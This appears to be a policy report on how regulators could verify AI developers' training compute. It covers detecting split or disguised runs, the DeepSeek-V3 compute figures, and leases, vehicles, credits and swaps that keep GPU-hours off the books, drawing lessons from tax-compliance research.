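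- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a central body.
- A developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that providers only partly meet the fourth assumption, and without it nobody can add up jobs at different companies. The third is also weak, because a developer that rents through two apparently unrelated companies will look like two customers.

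The method first compares each job with limits on its total operations, operations per second and the speed of the links between its machines. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as possible training. The method then adds up the customer's jobs that ran one after another, and any simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. If the total or the rate is too high, it flags the customer for inspection.

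Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would detect runs split into consecutive jobs, because it adds the jobs together. It would also detect disguised runs, because a developer can add fake activity to a job but can't remove the operations that training needs. If a run were split into simultaneous jobs, the data exchanged between them would reveal the split, unless the parts could train almost independently. Experiments with training methods that need about 500 times less communication have worked, but only on models of up to a billion parameters, with four servers of eight chips each.

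Seferis and Fist reached these conclusions by reasoning and didn't test the method on any workloads. They report no detection or false alarm rates, and there could be many false alarms. They want the speed limit to be so low that a developer staying under it would need at least three years to train a leading model. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the limit would be about 1,070 H100s at peak speed. For the European threshold, it would be about 107, which would probably catch many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Seferis and Fist accept extra inspections because few companies can afford to train leading models, but that reasoning is much weaker at the European threshold.

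### DeepSeek-V3: a declared run and a much larger chip stock

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training the model took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, using an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, among the developers of recent reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published details of its training methods or how it allocated its compute.

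Many readers compared the $5.6 million with the total budgets of American companies. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, then estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* (2025) that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, shared with its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer. It put the total cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure, and some people took this as evidence that DeepSeek had lied.

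| Figure | What it measured | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2.788 million GPU-hours | Chip time for the official training of one model | Earlier research, other models, answering users' requests and idle time |
| $5.6 million | Those hours at an assumed rent of $2 | The price of the chips, staff, data and earlier experiments |
| About 50,000 chips | An outside estimate of the chips available to DeepSeek | How many hours they ran, and on what |
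| About $1.6 billion | An outside estimate of the cost of the servers | How much of that cost belonged to any one model |

The figures are compatible because they measure different things. DeepSeek said that it trained the model on 2,048 chips, which would take about 57 days to supply 2.788 million GPU-hours. The run would therefore have used 4% of a stock of 50,000 chips for less than two months. At $30,000 each, the 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million to buy, 11 times the assumed rent, because the purchase price also covers years of use after the run. DeepSeek's report also said that the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments.

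The declared run also passes a rough check, but every input comes from DeepSeek itself. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the model formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 33% of what the H800s could do in 2.788 million chip-hours at their 16-bit peak speed. This utilisation is plausible, although the run did much of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, and the figure would be only half as high measured against the faster 8-bit peak.

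Searching DeepSeek's payments wouldn't have helped a regulator check the run, because the company apparently used chips that it or High-Flyer already controlled. The $5.6 million was a calculated cost, and there may never have been an invoice for it. The regulator would have needed the chip register and the job logs.

It would have needed the same records for the rest of the fleet. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips for a full year, they could have supplied 438 million GPU-hours, of which the declared run used 0.6%. Even if development took four times as much compute as the run, the top of Egan and Heim's range, that would account for only 2.5%. The remaining hours could have gone to other models, users' requests or High-Flyer's own work, or gone unused. SemiAnalysis's estimate is also uncertain, and some of the chips may not have arrived by the time of the run. But even with only 10,000 chips,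 the declared run would account for about 3% of a year's GPU-hours, and DeepSeek's report gave no figure for the rest.

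## Leases, affiliates and barter

Companies often get computing power without buying chips or paying a regular cloud bill. They lease equipment and buildings, use an affiliate's chips, as DeepSeek may have done with its parent's, or barter for compute. These arrangements have ordinary business reasons, but each leaves a record missing from the developer's own books. In most cases another company keeps a matching record that an auditor can request.

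### Leases

Developers lease when they want capacity sooner than they can build it, or don't want to tie up billions of dollars in buildings and equipment. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, said much of Meta's investment was for capacity that wouldn't open until 2027 or later, so the company was signing cloud deals to get more in 2026 (Computer Weekly, 2026).

Until 2019, a company could rent a data centre for ten years and mention the obligation only in a footnote. IFRS 16, which covers most countries outside the United States, and its American counterpart, ASC 842, ended this. ASC 842 has applied to listed companies since 2019 and to private ones since 2022. Under both standards, a company records its promised lease payments, discounted for interest, as a debt, and the right to use the leased item as an asset of about the same size.

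American rules divide leases into finance leases, which resemble buying the item on credit, and operating leases, which resemble ordinary rent. Both appear on the balance sheet, but on different lines. Microsoft owed $66.6 billion on finance leases and $21.9 billion on operating leases at 30 June 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Chips on an operating lease stay on the register of the lessor, the company that owns them, while the developer leasing them records a right to use them. A regulator that added up both companies' assets would count those chips twice.

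A company can also reclassify leases without changing what it rents. A US lease is usually a finance lease if it lasts at least 75% of the item's remaining life. According to *Microsoft*, from the investor newsletter techstock01 (2026), Microsoft began assuming in July 2026 that its data-centre buildings last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease on a new building then covers 60% of its life instead of all of it, so more of these leases count as ordinary rent, which Microsoft leaves out of its investment spending. Its investment spending forecast for 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, although its plans hadn't changed. Epoch AI's ownership estimates, which rely partly on investment spending, would need correcting for a shift like this.

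Many compute contracts are service contracts rather than leases. Under both standards, a contract is a lease only if it gives the customer control of a particular item, meaning that the customer gets nearly all the benefit of the item and decides how to use it. If the supplier can swap the item for another whenever that suits the supplier, the contract is for a service. A developer that rents 10,000 chips in named racks for three years and decides what runs on them probably has a lease. If the cloud company can instead supply any 10,000 chips of a certain type from wherever it chooses, the contract is probably for a service.

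Both developers get 263 million GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the one with the lease records a debt of roughly half a billion dollars, while the one with the service contract records no debt on the day it signs. It records the cost of the service as an expense each month instead. Microsoft, for example, includes the cost of AI training in research and development, along with salaries and other costs. An auditor who looked only at the balance sheet would find the lease but miss the service contract.

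Leases of 12 months or less can also stay off the balance sheet. A developer that leases 10,000 H100s for 11 months gets 80 million GPU-hours, enough for 11 training runs of 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. It must still disclose the year's total cost of short-term leases in a note, excluding leases of a month or less. Payments that vary with use are not counted as debt either, so a lease priced entirely per hour of use may add no debt.

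The total in a note to the accounts is still useful, because an auditor can ask for the list of contracts behind it. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026) reports $237.67 billion of non-cancellable contracts at 31 March 2026, mostly for outside cloud capacity and Meta's own investment in servers, data centres and consumer hardware. Meta had also promised to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, less whatever the provider sells to others. Only the provider knows how much of that capacity Meta will get, so the auditor needs a statement from the provider as well as the contract.

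### Leases signed but not yet begun

A company records a lease as debt only once the landlord makes the building or equipment available. Until then, it reports the promised payments only in a note to its accounts. At 30 June 2026, Microsoft had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started, nearly three times the $114.4 billion it still had to pay on leases already running. A year earlier, the figure for leases not yet started was $92.7 billion, according to Microsoft (2025). Meta's rose from $182.88 billion at the end of March 2026 to $278.99 billion at the end of June, and it signed about $68 billion more in July, according to BTW Media (2026).

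These leases are mainly for data centres, and an auditor can use them to estimate where chips will probably be and when. They aren't evidence that any chips are running, and some of Microsoft's depend on conditions that the parties haven't yet met. A data-centre lease normally states how much power the landlord will supply. At 1.4 kilowatts for each running H100, 100 megawatts would power about 71,000 of them.

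The auditor can also test whether the list is complete by accounting for its change over the year:

leases not yet begun at year end = opening total + newly signed − begun − cancelled

Microsoft's total rose by $236 billion in a year when it recorded about $29 billion of new lease assets. The auditor would ask which sites make up the $29 billion and compare their lease start dates with the power company's readings. If a site drew full power in March and the company says the lease began in July, the balance of GPU-hours has a four-month gap.

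### When a group combines its accounts

Large companies put assets into separate legal entities for reasons including tax, local law, shared risk and loans secured on one project. A parent company combines its accounts with those of the companies it controls, usually by holding more than half of the votes, and cancels out payments between them. If an Irish subsidiary owns chips and rents them to its American parent, the group's accounts include the chips but not the rent.

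A regulator would find those chips in the group's full asset register, but might miss them if it asked only for the parent's own register and cloud bills. The rent still appears in the subsidiary's ledger and in both companies' bank statements, so the auditor should get the ledger of each company in the group before the accountants combine them. Drawing up the GPU-hour balance for the whole group is simpler still.

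If a company owns between 20% and 50% of another, it usually doesn't combine their accounts. It records its share as an investment, in a single line that doesn't show the other company's chips, buildings or debts. Microsoft accounts for its stake of about 25% in OpenAI this way and says it may record such investments up to three months late if it can't get figures in time. An auditor comparing the two companies' books therefore needs to check that they cover the same months.

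A special-purpose vehicle is a company set up to hold particular assets and the debt that paid for them. Its owners' votes may give them little control, so a separate test determines whether another company must include it in its accounts. *Beyond the hype* (deepquarry and McKenna, 2026) explains that under American rules, a company must include a vehicle if the company both has power over the activities that matter most to the vehicle's financial results and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the vehicle.

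### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital formed a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. According to Meta (2025), the venture would spend about $27 billion on buildings and on equipment for power, cooling and network connections. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, and received about $3 billion from the venture. Meta will rent the campus for four years, with options to extend.

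Meta doesn't consolidate the venture in its accounts. In its quarterly report to 31 March 2026, Meta (2026) says that the venture's results depend most on finding new tenants or buyers for the campus, and that Meta has no power over this. The investment therefore appears as a single figure of $2.37 billion. The leases begin in 2029 and don't yet appear on the balance sheet. Meta also promised to pay the venture if Meta leaves and the campus has lost value, with the payment initially capped at about $28 billion. It considers a payment improbable, so it has recorded no liability for it. Meta discloses in a note that it could lose at most $45.99 billion, 19 times the recorded investment.

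Whether Meta applied the test correctly is disputed. Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal found some of Meta's assumptions implausible for a campus built to its own needs, according to deepquarry and McKenna. Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, a point that required especially difficult judgement. deepquarry and McKenna take no position on the accounting but warn that this label isn't evidence of aggressive accounting. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, said in December 2025 that such data-centre arrangements need careful evaluation.

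A compute regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the accounting test concerns financial control and the regulator wants to know who uses the chips. The venture's budget doesn't cover chips. If Meta buys the servers, they will be on its own register, at a site another company owns. An auditor who listed sites from the buildings Meta owns would miss the whole campus.

Many outside parties hold records of Meta's data-center venture with Blue Owl. Meta's announcement names the bond investor PIMCO, the insurance broker Marsh, and the engineering firm Arup, which assessed the project independently. Beignet Investor, the holding company that owns Blue Owl's share, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, according to the Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. Fortune (2025) reported that BlackRock bought more than $3 billion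 of them. Lenders competed for the deal largely because of Meta's guarantee, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), so they had good reason to study the guarantee's terms. Meta has since announced a similar venture in El Paso, Texas, in which BlackRock's funds will own 80%.

A special-purpose vehicle can also borrow money, buy chips and rent them to a developer, which then has no purchase invoice. Press reports in October 2025 described such a plan for xAI, in which a vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to the company for five years. Accounting rules should still put the lease on the developer's balance sheet if it controls particular chips for that long, but probably won't if the contract is for a computing service.

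The best way to find a vehicle like this is through its lenders. They usually take a legal claim on the chips in case the borrower doesn't repay, and in the United States they file a notice of it in a public state register. An auditor can search the register for vehicles that share a developer's address or directors, then ask the lender for the list of equipment. Some notices cover all the borrower's assets, so the register is more reliable for finding vehicles than for counting their chips. Company auditors already search for undisclosed related parties, which covers much of the remaining work.

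### Enron's vehicles

Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, strongly influenced the current American rules on vehicles. At the time, a company could leave a vehicle out of its accounts if independent investors controlled the vehicle and had supplied at least 3% of its capital. In 1997 Enron created a vehicle called Chewco to buy an outside investor's share of an energy partnership for $383 million. Nearly all the money came from a bank loan that Enron guaranteed and an advance from the partnership.

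The independent investors needed about $11.5 million at risk. They didn't have it, because $6.6 million in cash from the partnership secured the loans that paid for their stake. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, later told Congress that Enron hadn't shown it the agreement about this cash. The bank, Barclays, knew about the cash because it held it as security, so asking Barclays directly about side agreements might have exposed the problem four years earlier.

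In November 2001, Enron put Chewco and other vehicles back into its accounts, which cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by nearly $600 million and added $628 million to its debt at the end of 2000. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the PCAOB and led to fuller disclosure of off-balance-sheet arrangements. In 2003 the body that sets American accounting standards replaced the 3% rule with a test of who bears a vehicle's losses and receives its gains. In 2009 it added the question of who has power over the vehicle, which produced the test that Meta applied.

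Hyperion differs from Chewco in that Meta published its guarantee and its auditor examined the arrangement. Chewco's side agreement is the useful precedent for a compute regulator. A vehicle may lease its chips to one company under its main contract while a side agreement lets a developer use them at night or in an emergency. The auditor should request the lease and also ask the vehicle's lenders, investors and operator about every right to use the chips.

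### Renting abroad

Developers rent compute abroad because power and chips may be easier to get there, because local customers want their data kept nearby, or because export rules prevent them from buying the chips at home. They often sign the lease through a local subsidiary. If the group controls the subsidiary, the rent is part of the group's expenses, and an auditor can find the contract in the subsidiary's ledger. If an unrelated intermediary rents the chips and passes them on, the cloud company's records may contain only the intermediary's name.

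The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from a server maker, and that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, had arranged to use them from China. The deal appears to have been legal, since American controls did not yet cover remote access. The chips could supply about 50 million H100-hours a year, enough for seven runs of 10^25 FLOP.

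The sales and payment records could all be accurate and still not connect the chips with INF Tech. Nvidia would record a sale to the server maker, the server maker would record a sale to Indosat, and INF Tech would record a payment for a service. Only Indosat's rental contract would link the chips to the company using them. A regulator that followed the shipping records would trace the chips to Indosat, a telecoms company in Jakarta, and would then have to ask who rents the machines.

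Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, expected cloud companies to have little trouble checking who ultimately owns their large customers, because a new US law would soon require companies to report this to the government. But in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted domestic companies from that requirement, so cloud companies now have to rely more on their own checks.

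Heim and Egan proposed that American cloud companies report every six months how much compute they supply to each region of the world. The regulator could use a sudden rise to decide which country's providers to question, though not to identify a developer. Heim and Egan warned that a strict American rule could lead cloud companies to transfer overseas data centres to foreign companies that the rule doesn't cover, and the regional totals would then leave those centres out.

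### Compute paid for without cash

Barter suits both sides of many AI deals. A young developer needs a huge amount of compute before it has much revenue, and a cloud company or chip maker wants a share in the developer's growth and a large, committed customer. Suppose a cloud company invests $1 billion in a developer, $300 million in cash and $700 million in cloud credits. At $2 per H100-hour, the credits buy 350 million GPU-hours, enough for 50 runs of 10^25 FLOP. The developer's bank statements would show $300 million coming in but no payment for those GPU-hours, so a search of payments would miss them.

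The developer's full accounts should still record the deal. The developer issues shares, records the credits as a prepayment, and charges them to expenses as it uses them. An auditor can therefore start from the share register and check what the company received for each batch of shares. If it issued shares worth $1 billion and received $300 million in cash, it received the rest in some other form. American and international rules also require companies to disclose significant non-cash investment and financing deals, though private developers rarely publish their accounts.

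Press reports in 2023 said that much of Microsoft's investment in OpenAI took the form of cloud credits. Microsoft's 2026 accounts show that it has promised $13.0 billion and provided $11.9 billion, but they do not separate cash from credits. Because a company must disclose its dealings with a related party, the accounts do show that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including payments under an agreement to share OpenAI's revenue.

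If the whole sum had paid for compute at $2 an hour, it would have bought 12 billion H100-hours. Each $1 billion that was actually revenue sharing lowers the estimate by 500 million hours, enough for more than 70 runs of 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion on 30 June, a quarter of the year's total. A regulator that counted only OpenAI's payments up to that date would miss any compute those unpaid bills covered.

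Not all supplier investments hide compute in this way. In 2023 and 2024, Amazon agreed to invest a total of $8 billion in Anthropic, which uses Amazon as a main supplier of training compute. If Amazon invests cash and Anthropic uses it to pay its cloud bills, bank records show both payments. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier is partly funding its own sales, but a compute auditor can check them more easily than credits.

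Under a revenue share, a cloud company might supply compute now in return for 10% of the developer's sales over the next five years. The payments would arrive long after the months an auditor normally searches, and their size would depend on sales rather than GPU-hours. The cloud company's metering records would still show the hours and dates.

### Warrants and chips rented back

Chip makers have begun to offer their own shares to customers. In October 2025, AMD agreed to supply OpenAI with chips that would draw six gigawatts, and gave it warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. OpenAI receives the warrants in stages as deployments grow and AMD's share price reaches certain levels. The warrants in effect reduce the price of the chips, and a buyer would normally record the chips at the lower price.

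Warrants from a chip maker can make a chip count estimated from the buyer's accounts too low. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips at $30,000 each and receives warrants worth $1 billion from the chip maker. It deducts the warrants from the price and records the chips at $2 billion. An outsider who divides that figure by $30,000 would get 66,700 chips and miss a third of them. The chip maker also has to know how much capacity is in place before it releases each stage of the warrants, and this creates a new record. An auditor should ask for the evidence behind every release.

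Nvidia rents chips back from companies that buy them. In September 2025 CoreWeave announced an order, initially worth $6.3 billion, under which Nvidia must until April 2032 buy any capacity that CoreWeave can't sell to others. Nvidia's accounts for October 2025 listed about $26 billion of commitments to cloud providers, partly for its own research. These agreements make it easier for cloud companies to borrow and expand. They also mean that Nvidia, which trains models itself, may be using chips it has recorded as sold to a customer.

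If the two companies settle their bills separately, bank records show both payments. If they settle only the difference, a seller that supplies $500 million of chips and rents back $200 million of capacity receives a single payment of $300 million. An auditor who converted this payment into chips would find 60% of the purchase and none of the rental. Auditors can avoid this error by asking each company for a statement of everything it supplied to the other, before any amounts are offset.

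### How accountants value an exchange

Barter has no invoice price, so accountants estimate one. When a company pays a supplier in shares, American rules generally use the value of the shares, while international rules normally use the value of the service received. The choice can matter a lot for a private developer, whose shares have no market price. Cloud credits are also hard to value, because large customers rarely pay the list price. If the list price of an H100 is $4 an hour and the developer could have rented the same chips for $2, credits with a face value of $700 million buy 175 million hours but have a market value of $350 million.

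A regulator that divided the face value by the market price would get 350 million hours, twice the true figure. Dividing the market value by the list price would give 87.5 million, half the true figure. The value in the accounts is therefore a clue that a deal exists but a poor measure of the compute involved. The regulator can avoid both errors by using the provider's count of hours.

Swaps of compute for compute can leave even less in the accounts. Under American rules, companies normally record an exchange of assets or services at fair value only if it significantly changes their future cash flows. Suppose two developers lend each other 10 million GPU-hours, one in March and the other in September, to cover their busy periods. The swap barely changes either company's cash flows, so the accounts may show only the ordinary running costs of each company's own chips. Yet each has used 10 million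 hours that aren't in its own balance, enough for a run of 10^25 FLOP.

### The telecoms swaps

Around 2001, telecoms companies had laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed, and they sold each other rights to use it on a large scale, for 20 years or so. A carrier might sell a route for $100 million and buy one from the same company for the same price. It could report $100 million of revenue immediately but record the cost of its purchase at $5 million a year for 20 years. Both companies would look more profitable, although neither had gained any money.

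Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide cable network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. The SEC later found that it hadn't properly told investors how much these exchanges contributed to its headline figures. Qwest, another American carrier, removed about $950 million of swap revenue from its accounts. In 2004 it paid a $250 million penalty, without admitting or denying the charges, to settle a wider SEC case over more than $3.8 billion of revenue.

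In 2002 SEC staff told carriers to record such swaps at the book value of the capacity they gave up, which removed the instant revenue. The current US rule on cash flows dates from 2004, though standard-setters adopted it mainly to match international rules. These changes stop companies from inflating revenue with pointless exchanges, but they do not make compute swaps more visible and may make them less visible by keeping them out of revenue.

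The carriers also wanted investors to see their swaps, so they wrote contracts and exchanged payments. A developer doesn't have that incentive to put a swap of GPU-hours through its accounts. The auditor has to look for the swap in contracts, board minutes and the data centre's records, which should show jobs from accounts that don't belong to the owner. The other party to the swap should have matching records, and the auditor can ask that party for them.

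### Buying another model's outputs

A developer may pay for text that another company's model writes and train its own model on it. The seller's chips generate the text, so the buyer has no GPU-hours to record for that step. Suppose the buyer purchases one trillion tokens from a model with 400 billion active parameters. At two operations per active parameter per token, producing the text takes about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, or 8% of the European threshold. At $10 per million tokens, the invoice would be for $10 million and wouldn't list any chips.

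If the text isn't public, the compute used to generate it seems to belong in the buyer's declaration of FLOP under the European Commission's guidelines. It also belongs in the seller's balance of GPU-hours, where it looks like any other customer request. A regulator adding up FLOP from every developer would have to avoid counting it twice. The seller can supply the number of tokens and the name of the model, but the auditor also needs the model's size, which the seller may regard as secret.

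| Arrangement | Record missing from the developer's books | Record that survives | Test that can find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease of chips for more than a year | Purchase invoice | Lease debt, and the lessor's contract and serial numbers | Confirm chips and dates with the lessor |
| Short-term lease or service contract | Lease debt | Provider's bills and metering data | Read payments, and get a supplier statement for the full period |
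| Lease signed but not yet begun | Balance-sheet entry | Total in a note, and the landlord's contract | Account for changes in the total, and check start dates against power readings |
| Chips in another company of the group | Rent, which the group accounts cancel out | The other company's ledger and register | Draw up one balance for the whole group |
| Joint venture or special-purpose vehicle | Building or chips, replaced by an investment or a rental cost | Records of lenders, investors, engineers and power companies | Search for related parties and lenders' claims, then count chips at the site |
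| Renting abroad through an intermediary | Chip purchase. The cloud company may also lack the developer's name | Seller's shipping list and the intermediary's contract | Follow the chips to the data centre and ask who uses them |
| Credits or shares for compute | Cash payment | Share register and the provider's record of credits used | Ask what the company received for each share issue, and confirm hours with the provider |
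| Compute for a share of revenue | Payment during the period | Provider's metering data and the contract | Confirm hours by date |
| Chips bought with warrants attached | Part of the chips' cost | Seller's delivery records and the evidence for each release of warrants | Count chips instead of dividing cost by price |
| Chip seller renting capacity back | Part of both payments, if the companies settle only the difference | Invoices in each direction | Get a full statement from each company |
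| Swap of compute for compute | Payment, and sometimes any accounting entry | The other company's job logs and the contract | Read contracts and minutes, and look for outside accounts in the logs |
| Buying another model's outputs | GPU-hours | Seller's count of tokens | Confirm tokens and model with the seller, then estimate FLOP |

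## Studies of tax and trade: how much third-party records reduce misreporting

Most of the arrangements in the last section leave a record with a company other than the developer. Tax authorities have used such records for decades, and economists have measured how wage earners, small firms and importers report figures that they know someone else has also recorded. No comparable study of AI developers seems to exist yet, so these results can suggest where a compute declaration is likely to be wrong, but not how often.

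### Income that employers and banks report

In Denmark, employers and banks tell the tax authority what they paid each person, and the authority fills in much of the tax return before the taxpayer sees it. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied how much difference this makes, using a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. Auditors thoroughly checked a randomly chosen half and left the other half unaudited. The random sample gives a better estimate of misreporting among all taxpayers than ordinary audits do, because those usually target suspicious returns.

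People left out well under 1% of the income that someone else had already reported, but around 40% of the income that only they reported, such as earnings from self-employment. The next year the tax authority sent a random group letters threatening an audit. The letters raised self-reported income but had no effect on the income that employers and banks reported, presumably because there was almost nothing left to correct.

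The 40% is probably too low, since even a thorough audit can miss cash income that left no trace. The experiment also did not randomise which income had an outside record. People who want to cheat may choose work that pays in cash, so adding outside records for that work might not reduce misreporting to the level for wages.

American figures show a similar pattern. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, calls income more "visible" when others report it or withhold tax from it. The IRS's *Tax Gap Estimates for Tax Years 2014–2016* (2022) puts misreporting at 1% of the wages that people should have reported. For the income of non-farm sole proprietors, which hardly anyone else reports, the figure is 55%.

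Barry Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* gives the latest IRS projections, which are for tax year 2022. Taxpayers were projected to have failed to pay $696 billion on time, about 15% of what they owed. Understated returns accounted for $539 billion of this and missing returns for $63 billion. *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, by the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget-policy group, attributes $179 billion of the $381 billion in under-reported individual income tax to income with little or no outside reporting.

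The IRS based these figures on audits of 2014–2016 returns, adjusted to fit 2022 filing patterns, and the update due in autumn 2025 had still not appeared when Johnson wrote in 2026. Employers report wages and also withhold part of the tax, which they send to the government. The IRS finds that compliance is higher with outside reporting, and higher still when someone also withholds the tax. Cloud companies don't report GPU-hours to anyone or withhold anything, so the 1% misreporting rate for wages is a very optimistic guide to compute.

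### Sales that are also another firm's purchases

A value-added tax (VAT) gives companies a reason to keep records of each other's sales. Suppose that in Chile, where the rate is 19%, a mill sells flour to a bakery for $100 and the bakery sells the bread for $150, both before tax. The mill owes $19. The bakery owes $28.50 on its sales but can deduct the $19, so it pays $9.50. If the mill hides the sale, the bakery's books still show it. If the bakery agrees to hide it too, it loses its $19 deduction. A customer who buys a loaf can't deduct anything and has no reason to keep the receipt.

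Pomeranz (2015), in *No Taxation without Information*, tested whether the threat of an audit affects what firms declare. The Chilean tax authority wrote to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, saying it had selected them for analysis and might audit them if it found irregularities. About 307,000 other firms received no letter. The median VAT declared by firms in the first mailing rose by about 12%, then fell back to the control group's level over about 15 months. A separate letter about the authority's website had no effect, so firms were reacting to the audit threat and not just to receiving a letter from the authority.

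Pomeranz then looked at about 133,000 firms that sold to both consumers and other firms. After the letter, the probability that a firm declared more consumer sales than in the same month a year earlier rose by 1.33 percentage points. For sales to other firms it rose by 0.12 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. An audit can find hidden sales to firms more easily because the buyer has a record, so if firms had been hiding both kinds equally, the threat of audit should have raised declared sales to firms more. Pomeranz concludes that the buyers' records had already discouraged most cheating on those sales.

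This evidence is indirect because Pomeranz measured how firms responded to a threat and inferred from that how much they had been hiding. Some firms might also have read the letter as a warning about shop sales, although her interviews before the mailing gave no sign of this.

A second experiment tested the mechanism on 5,600 very small, mostly rural firms whose returns looked suspicious. The authority warned half of them of a coming audit and later summoned them all, but because of administrative delays and an earthquake it audited only 27%. From those firms' books it identified 2,829 trading partners. Suppliers of the warned firms became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier. Declarations by the warned firms' customers did not change significantly. A firm that expects an audit wants proper receipts for its purchases, and its suppliers then have to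 declare the sales.

Pomeranz distinguishes unilateral from collusive evasion, and a compute regulator would need to do the same. In unilateral evasion, the buyer's and seller's books don't match, and the cheat hopes nobody will compare them. In collusive evasion, both parties leave the sale out of their books. Reconciling a developer's records with a cloud company's catches only unilateral evasion. To catch both companies hiding the same rental, the regulator needs a record that neither of them wrote, such as the chip maker's shipping list or the power company's meter readings.

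Records also did little by themselves. Most Chilean firms kept handwritten books that the authority saw only during an audit, and among the suspicious firms the paper trail worked poorly until an audit seemed likely. A regulator that can request records from cloud companies but never does should expect a similar result. The effect of the Chilean letters faded, so one round of checks probably won't keep declarations accurate for long.

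In Chile, the tax authority also approves and stamps receipts, which carry serial numbers, so an auditor can ask a firm to explain any missing number. Similarly, if each cloud company numbered its invoices to each developer in a separate sequence, a regulator holding invoices 1 to 11 and 13 would know to ask for number 12. The developer could still hide an invoice at the end of the sequence, so the regulator would need to get the last number from the cloud company.

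### Corrections that cancel out

Outside records covered only part of the tax return in Ecuador, and firms offset most of their revenue corrections by declaring higher costs. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) covers firms that Ecuador's tax authority contacted because they had declared less revenue than other sources suggested. Firms that amended their returns raised their declared revenue, matching the authority's figure when it gave one, but they also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. On average, a firm that admitted $100,000 of missing sales would have paid tax on only $4,000 more profit.

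The authority chose these firms because their figures didn't match, so they aren't typical of Ecuadorian firms. Some of the extra costs may also have been real, since a firm that hides sales may hide the purchases it made to supply them. But if firms had simply forgotten to report these costs, the costs would be unlikely to nearly always come to almost the same amount as the unreported sales.

Slemrod, Collins and colleagues (2017) found similar behaviour in the United States, in *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* Since 2011, companies that process card payments have reported each business's yearly card receipts to the IRS. The sole proprietors most affected by the change declared up to 24% more receipts, but largely offset the increase by declaring more expenses, which nobody else reports. The 24% figure doesn't apply to small businesses in general,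 and the new reports don't cover cash.

Third-party records probably reduce misreporting of wages more than of business income because an employee has few other figures to adjust on a tax return. A business can change the costs it reports, and an AI developer can likewise change its figures for idle time, experiments and answering users' requests.

Suppose a cloud company's reply reveals 20 million GPU-hours that a developer left out. The developer adds them to its total but also raises its figures for idle time and users' requests by a combined 19.2 million hours, offsetting 96% of the addition, the same proportion as in Ecuador. The unexplained balance grows by only 0.8 million hours, far too few for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, although the missing 20 million could have been enough for nearly three such runs at 40% utilisation.

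The regulator can make this harder by collecting the developer's figures for idle time and users' requests, with the supporting logs, before it reveals what the cloud company reported. It should also not tell the developer the size of the discrepancy, because Ecuadorian firms revised their reported revenue to match the figure they were given. If the developer later raises its reported idle time by about as many hours as it had left out, the regulator should check the new figure more closely than the old one.

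### Two customs records of the same goods

Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, compared Hong Kong's records of exports to China with China's records of imports from Hong Kong. The two should roughly agree for each type of product. Importers had a reason to understate their goods in China, where they owed tax on them, but exporters had little reason to do so in Hong Kong, a free port.

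Even honest records would differ because of shipping costs and errors at either border, so Fisman and Wei looked at whether the gap grew with the Chinese tax rate, since ordinary errors shouldn't depend on it. The gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax, so a product taxed at 40% would have a gap about a third larger than one taxed at 30%.

They also found signs that importers were mislabelling goods. The gap for a product tended to be smaller when closely related products carried higher taxes, as it would if importers were declaring the higher-taxed products under the lower-taxed category. Suppose China taxed large servers at 20% and office computers at 5%. If importers declared servers as office computers, recorded server imports would be too low and office computer imports too high, but total computer imports would still look about right.

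The study can't identify which importers cheated, and its estimate for one pair of trading partners may not apply elsewhere. But its method suits compute well, because it offers a way to distinguish concealment from honest errors in a balance of GPU-hours.

There are too few large AI developers for a regulator to compare hundreds of them, but it could compare sites and months within one developer. If about 1% of GPU-hours are unexplained at every site and in every month, poor measurement is a likely reason. If most of the unexplained hours are in clusters with the fast links that training needs, or in the months before a model release, the developer has more to explain. A regulator should also compare neighbouring categories, such as training and exempt experiments.

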